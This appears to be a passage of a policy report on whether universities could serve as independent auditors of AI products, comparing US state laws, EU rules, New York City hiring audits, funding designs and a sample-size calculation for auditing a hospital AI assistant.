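AB 1405 requires an auditor to decline an audit if it has any financial or other tie to the auditee that people could reasonably expect to weaken its independence or objectivity. A reasonable audit fee alone does not count as such a tie. No court or agency has applied this requirement yet, so the outcomes below are estimates, except where the law gives a fixed rule.

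| Tie to the auditee | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| The auditee gave the audit centre a large research gift | The centre should decline, since the exception for audit fees does not cover gifts |
| The auditee gave the money to another faculty | Uncertain, and may depend on whether the university or a separate body is the registered auditor |
| The university buys a campus licence at the usual price | The university could probably accept |
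| The auditee discounts the licence or combines it with research money | Doubtful, because the university would lose something if the relationship ended |
| The university materially helped to design, set up or run the audited system for the auditee | The university must decline, because auditors may not assess their own work |
| A researcher had a major role in the audited system as the auditee's employee in the past 12 months | The university must leave that person off the team |
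| A doctoral student on the team wants a job with the auditee | The student may not seek or accept one while taking part in the audit |

The campus licence is the easier case, because a rule that barred every customer from auditing would leave few auditors. California State University pays OpenAI for ChatGPT, but accountancy firms buy AI subscriptions too. The licence would matter more if the university had publicly committed to teaching plans that depend on ChatGPT.

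A gift is harder to judge because the law sets no threshold for its size and no waiting period after the money runs out (the 12-month rule covers former employees, not former grant holders). A $20,000 equipment grant from five years ago should not disqualify anyone, whereas a current gift that pays half the centre's salaries clearly should. Most cases will fall between these, and the academic who has to decide is badly placed to judge whether a donor's money would "reasonably be expected" to affect the audit.

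### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the yearly audits begin in 2028. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

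The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill that predates the final text, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of such models, and gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. But the developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict their note-taking.

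The ban on financial interests could be a problem for universities, because many have endowments that hold shares in companies such as Google's parent or Nvidia, often through externally managed funds. That version of the bill does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a small indirect holding would disqualify a university. Accountancy firms have long tracked their partners' shares to avoid conflicts of interest, but few research centres have needed to do this.

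The Illinois law would do little to address harm from the hospital assistant. In that version of the bill, a catastrophic risk is one where a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or attacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Harm to one patient at a time in a hundred hospitals would not meet this definition. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes California's and New York's laws on the largest models as similarly narrow.

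Connecticut's pilot is voluntary but covers a wider range of harms, including personal injury, property damage and loss of privacy. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state will approve up to five verification organisations to check AI models between July 2027 and June 2030. The law refers to models throughout, but an organisation must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change in its intended use or the setting where people use it. The checks would therefore cover at least some of the downstream system.

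Applicants in Connecticut propose their own definition of acceptable risk and the measures they will use. Academics may be good at this, since it requires subject knowledge and careful measurement. But if several organisations cover the same harm, a company could choose the one with the easiest standard. The state can prevent this through the minimum standards it must agree with each organisation.

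The University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy will develop the criteria for evaluating the pilot, advise the state on the evaluation and report to legislators by 31 January 2029. The institute will therefore act as a check on the auditors, but it won't repeat their tests. The evaluation is due by the end of 2028, 18 months after the pilot starts, so it may have few completed verifications to study.

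| | Must anyone have an audit? | Does it reach downstream systems? | Place of universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not under these two laws | Yes, since they cover AI systems as well as models | SB 813 names them as possible auditors |
| Illinois | Yes, large developers, every year from 2028 | Hardly | Any competent third party may apply for the work |
| Connecticut | No | Partly, through changes in use and setting | One university helps to evaluate the pilot |

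### Paid auditors and vetted researchers in Europe

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those under the European Union's Digital Services Act. That law covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It is useful here mainly as a model, because no hiring screener or hospital assistant is likely to have that many users. A general chatbot could, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025.

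The Act separates auditing from research, two roles that a university might otherwise try to combine. Article 37 makes each platform pay for a yearly audit. Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to platform data so they can study risks to society and whether the platform's remedies work.

| | Auditor under Article 37 | Vetted researcher under Article 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The platform | A national regulator, which vets each application |
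| Who pays them | The platform | Not the platform, as a rule, and applicants must disclose their funding |
| Independence | No related consulting for a year before or after, no fee tied to the result, and no more than ten years in a row | Independent of commercial interests and attached to a research organisation |
| Question | Whether the platform meets its legal duties | The researcher's own, within the purposes that the law allows |
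| Result | A positive or negative opinion, with or without comments if positive | Findings that the researcher must make public free of charge |
| Repetition | Every year | No duty to repeat |

Nothing in Article 37 excludes a university with the necessary expertise. But an auditor has to cover all the platform's duties every year, which takes a large team for a service the size of YouTube. Article 40 suits academics much better. It addresses the worry about secrecy by making publication a condition of access to data, while the regulator and the platform can still require safeguards for personal data and trade secrets.

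A right of access can take years to become useful. The main rules for vetted researchers came into force on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the Act began to apply to the largest platforms. Researchers have had a separate right to publicly visible data for longer, but platforms have resisted it. In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made researchers go through burdensome procedures to get this data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to it. These cases suggest that academics will need a regulator willing to enforce their rights.

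### Notified bodies and external evaluators under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets providers check their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring and education. For example, it does not require an independent audit of a hiring screener before it goes on sale.

Some other products need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products against EU law. These include certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The hospital assistant would probably come under these rules if the vendor intended it to inform diagnosis or treatment, but perhaps not if it only drafted notes. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

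Universities can be notified bodies. The materials testing institute at the University of Stuttgart is one for construction products. Qualifying to assess AI is harder, because neither a notified body nor its senior managers or assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems. Many universities build AI for medicine or education, whereas few sell construction products. A university would probably need to set up a legally separate body with its own management, permanent staff and liability insurance, and that body would be much like its commercial competitors.

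External evaluators have a different role for the underlying models. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to using qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for an evaluator and cannot find one. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

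An appointment by the Commission would suit a university well, because the Commission, rather than the developer, would choose the evaluator and could demand access, including to source code. The academics would supply evidence and leave the legal decision to the Commission, much as the voting-machine reviewers did for California. However, this power covers models, so the academics would mostly be unable to examine a vendor's filters and instructions.

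### Whether a university could win accreditation

The accreditation standard depends on the work. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, which are the procedures an organisation uses to run itself. Universities already operate accredited testing laboratories in fields such as materials and chemistry. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to use validated methods, keep records and compare its results with those of other laboratories. An academic centre could do this for a fixed set of tests, though it would need staff who stay longer than a typical grant lasts.

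ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the newest of the relevant standards. It adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A university could meet it in principle, but would face two serious obstacles. First, the certifier must return every year and recertify the client every three years, which is difficult for a centre on short grants. Second, ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars every part of the certifier's legal entity from advising on management systems. A business school that advised companies on their procedures could therefore disqualify a computer science centre at the same university, unless the centre was a separate legal entity.

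A university also has less reason to want this accreditation. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 confirms that a company has suitable procedures for managing AI, but it does not show that the hospital assistant gives correct drug doses, which is the kind of question a medical school is best placed to answer. Laboratory accreditation is more modest but would suit a university better.

### What New York City's hiring audits produced

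New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits of a downstream AI product. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, using the same ratio that Northeastern University checked for pymetrics, but the law sets no passing score.

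The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop or distribute the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. They require no accreditation, and a university could easily qualify. A research gift from the vendor might not disqualify it, because receiving money from a company is not obviously the same as having a financial interest in it. California's wording would exclude more auditors who receive such gifts.

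For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted audit reports and 13 (3.3%) had posted notices to candidates.

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so these figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 employers used such tools, to 100%, if only the 18 with audit reports did. Outsiders cannot tell where in that range the true rate lies, a problem that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Employers whose audits show large gaps between groups also have a reason to decide that the law does not apply to them,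 so the published reports probably show smaller gaps than a full set would.

The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The state had in effect back-checked the regulator, and the discrepancy was almost as large as the one among Gujarat's pollution auditors.

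The audits varied in quality. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of auditing. It did not define clearly enough which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, vendors and employers decided these questions themselves, in ways that did not protect job applicants. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common bad audits were, but the low number of published reports is consistent with their account.

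A university auditor would have faced most of the same problems. It would have had no more power than a firm to make an employer admit that the law applied, or to add questions about disability or age that the law left out. Academics did more good by studying whether the law worked. Students produced some of the best evidence on that question using web browsers, at low cost and without needing anyone's permission.

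### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The first platform audits under the Digital Services Act came out in late 2024, and none of the best-known platforms chose a university as its auditor. Large accountancy firms did many of the audits. For example, EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. X used FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a company that grew out of research at University College London.

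Auditors reported that platforms had failed to meet particular duties, and the platforms had to respond to the auditors' recommendations. That is more criticism than many sceptics of letting companies pay for their own audits would predict. But the overall opinions are hard to interpret because a single failed duty makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform that fails one minor duty can receive the same verdict as one that fails ten serious ones.

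It is harder to know whether the auditors missed anything. The Act's duties on risks to society are vague, and the Commission's audit rules have platforms supply the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. An auditor who relies heavily on those benchmarks may confirm that a platform did what it planned without asking whether the plan was good enough. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were among the most important.

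Before these reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms would standardise the work and lose much of what researchers had learned about testing algorithms. They based this prediction on the text of the laws and the habits of the audit industry. Testing it would require back-checks like those in Gujarat. Vetted researchers could now try this for some questions, since they are allowed to study whether a platform's measures against risk are adequate.

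### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that includes outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it also includes commitments on internal controls and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

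Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies later agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

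Under these deadlines, auditors may start work a month before the companies have the standards they will be audited against. The companies will write those standards themselves. An audit done before then could still usefully assess risk, but it could not yet check compliance.

Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the criticism is right. Under these terms, a company that hired a friendly auditor to read a few documents would keep its promise as fully as one that hired a strict auditor and gave it broad access.

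A university could therefore accept one of these contracts, but the timetable makes it unlikely. The companies set the deadline less than a month in advance. Universities often take longer than that to agree on intellectual property and publication terms, so firms with standard contracts have a clear advantage. The accord covers the developers' own models, so a hospital or school would learn little from these audits about the products it buys.

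Companies made similar voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, but the public evidence that they kept them is very uneven, with especially little on how they protected their models from theft. If the new auditors' names, contracts and findings stay private, outsiders will again be unable to tell whether companies have kept their promises.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed independent evaluators, which could give outsiders much better access than a short visit. An evaluator who works inside a company for months can see how a model changes, talk to the people who train it and notice problems that nobody would have put in a report. METR and Redwood's investigators had to return to OpenAI twice to correct their first impressions, and an embedded evaluator would have had time to do this as part of the job.

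Long stays also bring people closer to their hosts. American bank regulators have for decades posted examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that examiners were often too deferential to the banks, even though they drew public salaries and had legal authority, whereas evaluators at an AI company have only the company's promise to rely on. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes about publishing evaluators' findings have already begun.

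A university could lend staff for such a post and keep paying them, so that the evaluator would have a job to return to after an unwelcome finding. The company could still end the evaluator's access, however. The university would need written terms on what the evaluator may examine, who can remove them and what they may publish afterwards. It should also ask whether the evaluator may follow a problem into other companies' products that use the model, since a fault that looks minor in the developer's tests may be serious on a hospital ward.

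## Ways to organise an academic audit role

A university that wants to audit AI products has to settle who selects it, who pays, who may publish the findings and who repeats the work after an update. The table compares four possible designs, and a country could use more than one.

| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who publishes | Who repeats the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university unit that charges fees | The vendor, or a customer such as a hospital | The same client | The unit, if its contract allows | The unit, if the client renews |
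| A consortium that takes assignments from a clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | AI companies, through a common fund | Depends on the clearinghouse's rules | Any qualified auditor the clearinghouse assigns |
| A publicly funded standing laboratory | The laboratory or a regulator | Taxpayers | The laboratory, within the law | The laboratory |
| Academics who validate methods and back-check firms | An oversight body, which picks the audits to check | Research grants, or a reserved part of a common fund | The academics on methods, the oversight body on individual audits | A firm, while the academics check a sample |

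A fee-charging unit is the quickest to set up because it needs no new law or public body. But if the client is the vendor, the unit is in the same position as any commercial auditor, even under a rule like California's ban on fees that depend on the result. The university could limit the share of the unit's income from any one client. However, a new unit with five clients paying equal fees gets 20% of its income from each, so a strict limit might close it before it was established.

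### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal body that would accredit auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay a fee to fund the system. A group of universities could seek accreditation together, with a medical school judging clinical errors and a computer science department examining security.

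The opt-in fee is the weak point because a vendor that expects a bad result can stay out, unless insurers or hospitals refuse to deal with vendors that stay out. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. A federal clearinghouse could have the same problem.

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed requiring companies to pay into a pooled fund in advance, on a sliding scale. One body would decide who qualifies as an independent verification organisation, and a separately governed fund administrator would assign and pay the auditors. Auditors would bid by submitting a test plan, and a committee would check that the bids were technically adequate before comparing prices. A company could object that an auditor had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification,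 but it could not pick a replacement.

The administrator would pay auditors for reaching milestones, such as completing data collection, without seeing their findings. The fund would include a protected reserve for replication, incidents and retests, and neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto its use. This reserve may be the most useful part of the scheme for universities, because research grants rarely pay for repeat work.

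Kalkar and colleagues have a stake in the scheme. They work at organisations involved in evaluating AI, including Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two of them organise a shared testing project at Virginia State University that might qualify for the fund's grants. Their argument for taking the choice of auditor away from companies is still sound, but their stake is a reason to be more sceptical of their view of how much evaluation the market needs. Most of the bodies in the scheme do not exist yet. The scheme also calls for an arbitration authority and panels to review disputed findings, which may be too elaborate for hundreds of small vendors.

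Tech Policy Press describes a simpler fund, run by an independent nonprofit, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. But a fund that relies on goodwill can run out. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still needs Meta to top it up.

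### Public laboratories and the Health Effects Institute

A publicly funded laboratory needs no clients. It can employ permanent staff, keep private test cases and retest products after every update. It would still need a legal right to test products whose vendors refuse to cooperate.

It would also depend on a government with interests of its own. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US Commerce Department's AI safety centre, officially an independent division, have been reporting informally to a White House office. A laboratory inside a university would be somewhat better protected because the university employs the staff, but a government can still put pressure on it through its budget, as the US government did when it froze Harvard's grants.

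Joint funding can make a laboratory less dependent on any one funder. The Health Effects Institute, an American research organisation founded in 1980, studies the effects of air pollution with money from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee chooses and oversees the research, and another reviews the results. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, the committees work independently of the sponsors and each other, so neither the regulator nor the carmakers decide whether a study is sound.

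The Institute's best-known project resembled a back-check. In the 1990s, studies by researchers at Harvard and the American Cancer Society linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups objected to new pollution limits because outsiders could not examine the confidential health data behind these studies. The Institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team got access to the data and largely confirmed the findings in 2000.

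A similar institute for AI could let a university team examine patient records and vendor logs that the hospital and vendor would not share with each other. But the reanalysis took about three years, and a vendor might replace a hospital's AI assistant several times in that period. The Institute also does research and does not decide whether a particular car is fit for sale. An AI institute could therefore copy its separation of funders from reviewers more easily than its way of working.

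### Academics who check methods and other auditors

Kalkar and colleagues list academic laboratories, measurement institutes and standards bodies as possible "validation institutions", which would study whether audit methods work and share test materials and protocols. This is probably the easiest of the four designs for a university. Much of the work is publishable research, and the university would not have to be ready whenever a vendor updates its product, as a commercial firm does.

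Back-checks fit less well into their scheme. Validation institutions would receive only anonymous, combined results, which can't show whether a particular firm told the truth about a product. The oversight body would hold the full reports, and panels of designated auditors would do the repeat assessments. A university that wanted to back-check firms would have to qualify as an auditor or persuade the oversight body to share those reports.

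Proficiency tests would need less access. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into auditors' routine work without telling them which cases are tests. For example, a medical school could plant chart summaries with known errors among those a firm's doctors review, then count how many errors the doctors catch.

### Britain's market approach

The British government is trying to improve the market for audits without selecting the auditors itself. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 workers. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of that market.

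DSIT considered certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying audit processes and accrediting audit firms. It preferred to start with individuals because the standards for processes and firms were immature, and an official certificate might suggest a consensus that did not exist. DSIT also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance tools. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the chartered institute for IT, is leading the work to develop the profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute have central roles in the work on measurement.

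Universities could contribute by offering better courses for auditors, which they could do without having audit clients. Research for DSIT with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train auditors in-house because relevant courses are expensive and few are of practical use.

This approach is cheaper than a clearinghouse and less likely to lock poor methods into law. But better training does not change who hires the auditor, and DSIT itself says the quality of the services being sold is unclear.

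### What the assurance levels and AEF-1 require

An audit report should also tell readers how much confidence to place in it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company.
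- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage founded a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits, so he has an interest in demand for them.

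A similar scale could work for downstream products. A medical school with a test account, the vendor's documents and some logs could probably reach the equivalent of AAL-1 for the hospital assistant. It would also need people from other departments or a partner firm who can assess the vendor's security and management to reach AAL-2. A centre with only an ordinary account should not claim any level, because Brundage and colleagues define an audit as based on non-public information.

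The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the evaluator's working conditions. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the nonprofit founded and chairs the forum. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, has explained how it meets the standard.

| Requirement | SecureBio's practice | Could a university meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Requests versions without safety filters and reports when access was inadequate | Only with the vendor's help, and the vendor may not control the underlying model |
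| Few conflicts of interest | Sometimes charges for its costs, never accepts money tied to results, and discloses its funding | Probably for a centre, but less easily for a whole university |
| Control over the analysis | Chooses the methods and writes its own public report | Yes, with a firm contract |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes the settings, results and access it had | Yes, since academics do this routinely |
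| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous or proprietary details | Yes, with secure facilities |

Meeting AEF-1 would not prove that a university was independent. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through donors and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps matter for universities, where a postdoc may be waiting for a job offer from the audited company and a major donor may own shares in it.

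A later open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter in one respect. It says organisations with evaluators inside leading AI companies should have no other significant commercial business with those companies. A large campus licence for a company's chatbot could break that rule.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Adan and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for joint testing programmes, a written agreement that provides access for several years and sets out how to renew it. The vendor then has less power over the current report because it has already promised future access.

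### Safeguards and their costs

Kalkar and colleagues would require recusal for anyone who owns shares in the auditee or has a close relative who does. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work. In a small medical specialty, these rules might exclude the only doctor on campus who knows the product well.

Disclosing interests costs less, but it leaves readers to guess how much each interest matters. It also fails if people forget or hide their interests, so the university would have to pay someone to check the declarations.

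Fixing the test plan in advance makes it harder to drop a test that gives an awkward result. Kalkar and colleagues propose recording the question, product version, affected groups, methods and necessary evidence before testing starts, and requiring auditors to justify later changes. *PREP-Eval v1.0* provides a step-by-step protocol especially suited to small and medium-sized teams. But serious faults may turn up outside the plan. Auditors should still pursue these and report them separately from the planned tests.

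The contract should guarantee publication by a fixed date and limit what the vendor can redact. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), accepts withholding details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil a test. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but does not let them hide poor results, and it states whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

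Some vendors will refuse these terms, and those vendors may have the most to hide. Others might sign but withhold evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let auditors report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a vendor could not pass by withholding records.

Permanent staff should do the core work, since students leave and have to publish. But the university would have to pay these staff between audits, and students would get less practice. Students could still help validate methods or plant the test errors.

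The centre would also need secure facilities, restricted computers and background checks on staff to protect patient records and the vendor's secrets. Teaching hospitals already protect patient data, so the extra cost would be lower for them than for most computer science departments. Working on the vendor's premises would be cheaper still, but would let the vendor control when and how the auditors worked.

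Finally, the centre would need insurance. A hospital or patient might sue if the centre missed a dangerous fault, and a vendor might sue over a critical report. A university's existing cover for research may not extend to paid opinions, and insurers have few past claims on which to base a price. Kalkar and colleagues report that a federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would make insurance cheaper, but an injured patient might have no claim against a careless auditor.

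### An illustrative audit of the hospital assistant

The figures in this example are illustrative. A university centre wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the hospital assistant's chart summaries contain a serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The centre needs enough summaries to bring this chance down to 5% when p is 0.1%:

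(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The centre therefore needs about 3,000 summaries with no serious errors. If a doctor takes ten minutes to compare each one with the patient's chart, the review takes 500 hours. With four model updates a year, the reviews would take 2,000 hours, which is more than a full-time job for one doctor. At $150 an hour, each review would cost $75,000 and a year's reviews $300,000, excluding engineers and insurance. Updates could be more frequent, since Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers.

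The assistant would need an error rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If it made a serious error in one summary in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it would pass only 22% of the time. At one error in 10,000 summaries, it would pass 74% of the time.

The centre could allow one error, but it would then need about 4,750 summaries and 790 hours. It would have to choose this rule before testing began. If it started with 3,000 summaries and extended the test only after finding one error, the chance of passing an assistant whose error rate is exactly at the limit would rise from 5% to almost 8%.

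Doctors also miss errors. If the reviewers caught only 80% of planted errors, finding no errors in 3,000 summaries would support an upper limit on the error rate of about 0.125%, not 0.1%.

Each design would pay for the 2,000 hours differently:

- **Fee-charging unit:** The vendor or a hospital would pay the $300,000. A vendor with 100 hospital customers could recover $3,000 from each, but a single hospital would probably stop after the first review. A vendor could also save money by calling an update too minor to retest.
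- **Consortium and clearinghouse:** Companies' fees would pay for the reviews. Under the scheme of Kalkar and colleagues, fees would take account of material changes, so a vendor that updated often would pay more. With an opt-in fee, that vendor might leave instead.
- **Public laboratory:** The laboratory would use its own budget. Ten competing assistants would require 20,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time doctors, so it would probably have to choose which products to test.
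- **Validation and back-checks:** The vendor or a common fund would pay a commercial firm for the main reviews. If academics repeated 20% of them, as the checkers in Gujarat did, they would need 400 hours a year, or $60,000 from a grant or reserve. The 600 summaries they checked each time would be too few to confirm the 0.1% limit independently, but could show whether the firm's doctors had judged them accurately.

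A smaller retest would be enough after a minor update. The centre could run the same 3,000 charts through the old and new versions and ask doctors to read only the summaries that had changed in substance. If 10% had changed, the doctors would spend 50 hours reading 300 summaries. One full review and three of these retests would take 650 hours a year, instead of 2,000 for four full reviews.

If the doctors found no serious errors in the changed summaries, the 0.1% limit would still hold, because their earlier judgements would apply to the rest. The comparison software may miss some changes, so doctors should also read a random sample of the summaries it marks as unchanged. The centre must also keep the charts secret. SecureBio keeps some of its test tasks private and checks whether models do worse on them than on its other tasks.

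The centre should repeat the full review if the vendor switches to another foundation model, since most of the summaries may change. It also needs to do a full review with new charts if the assistant takes on a new task, such as drafting prescriptions, or moves to a hospital with very different patients.
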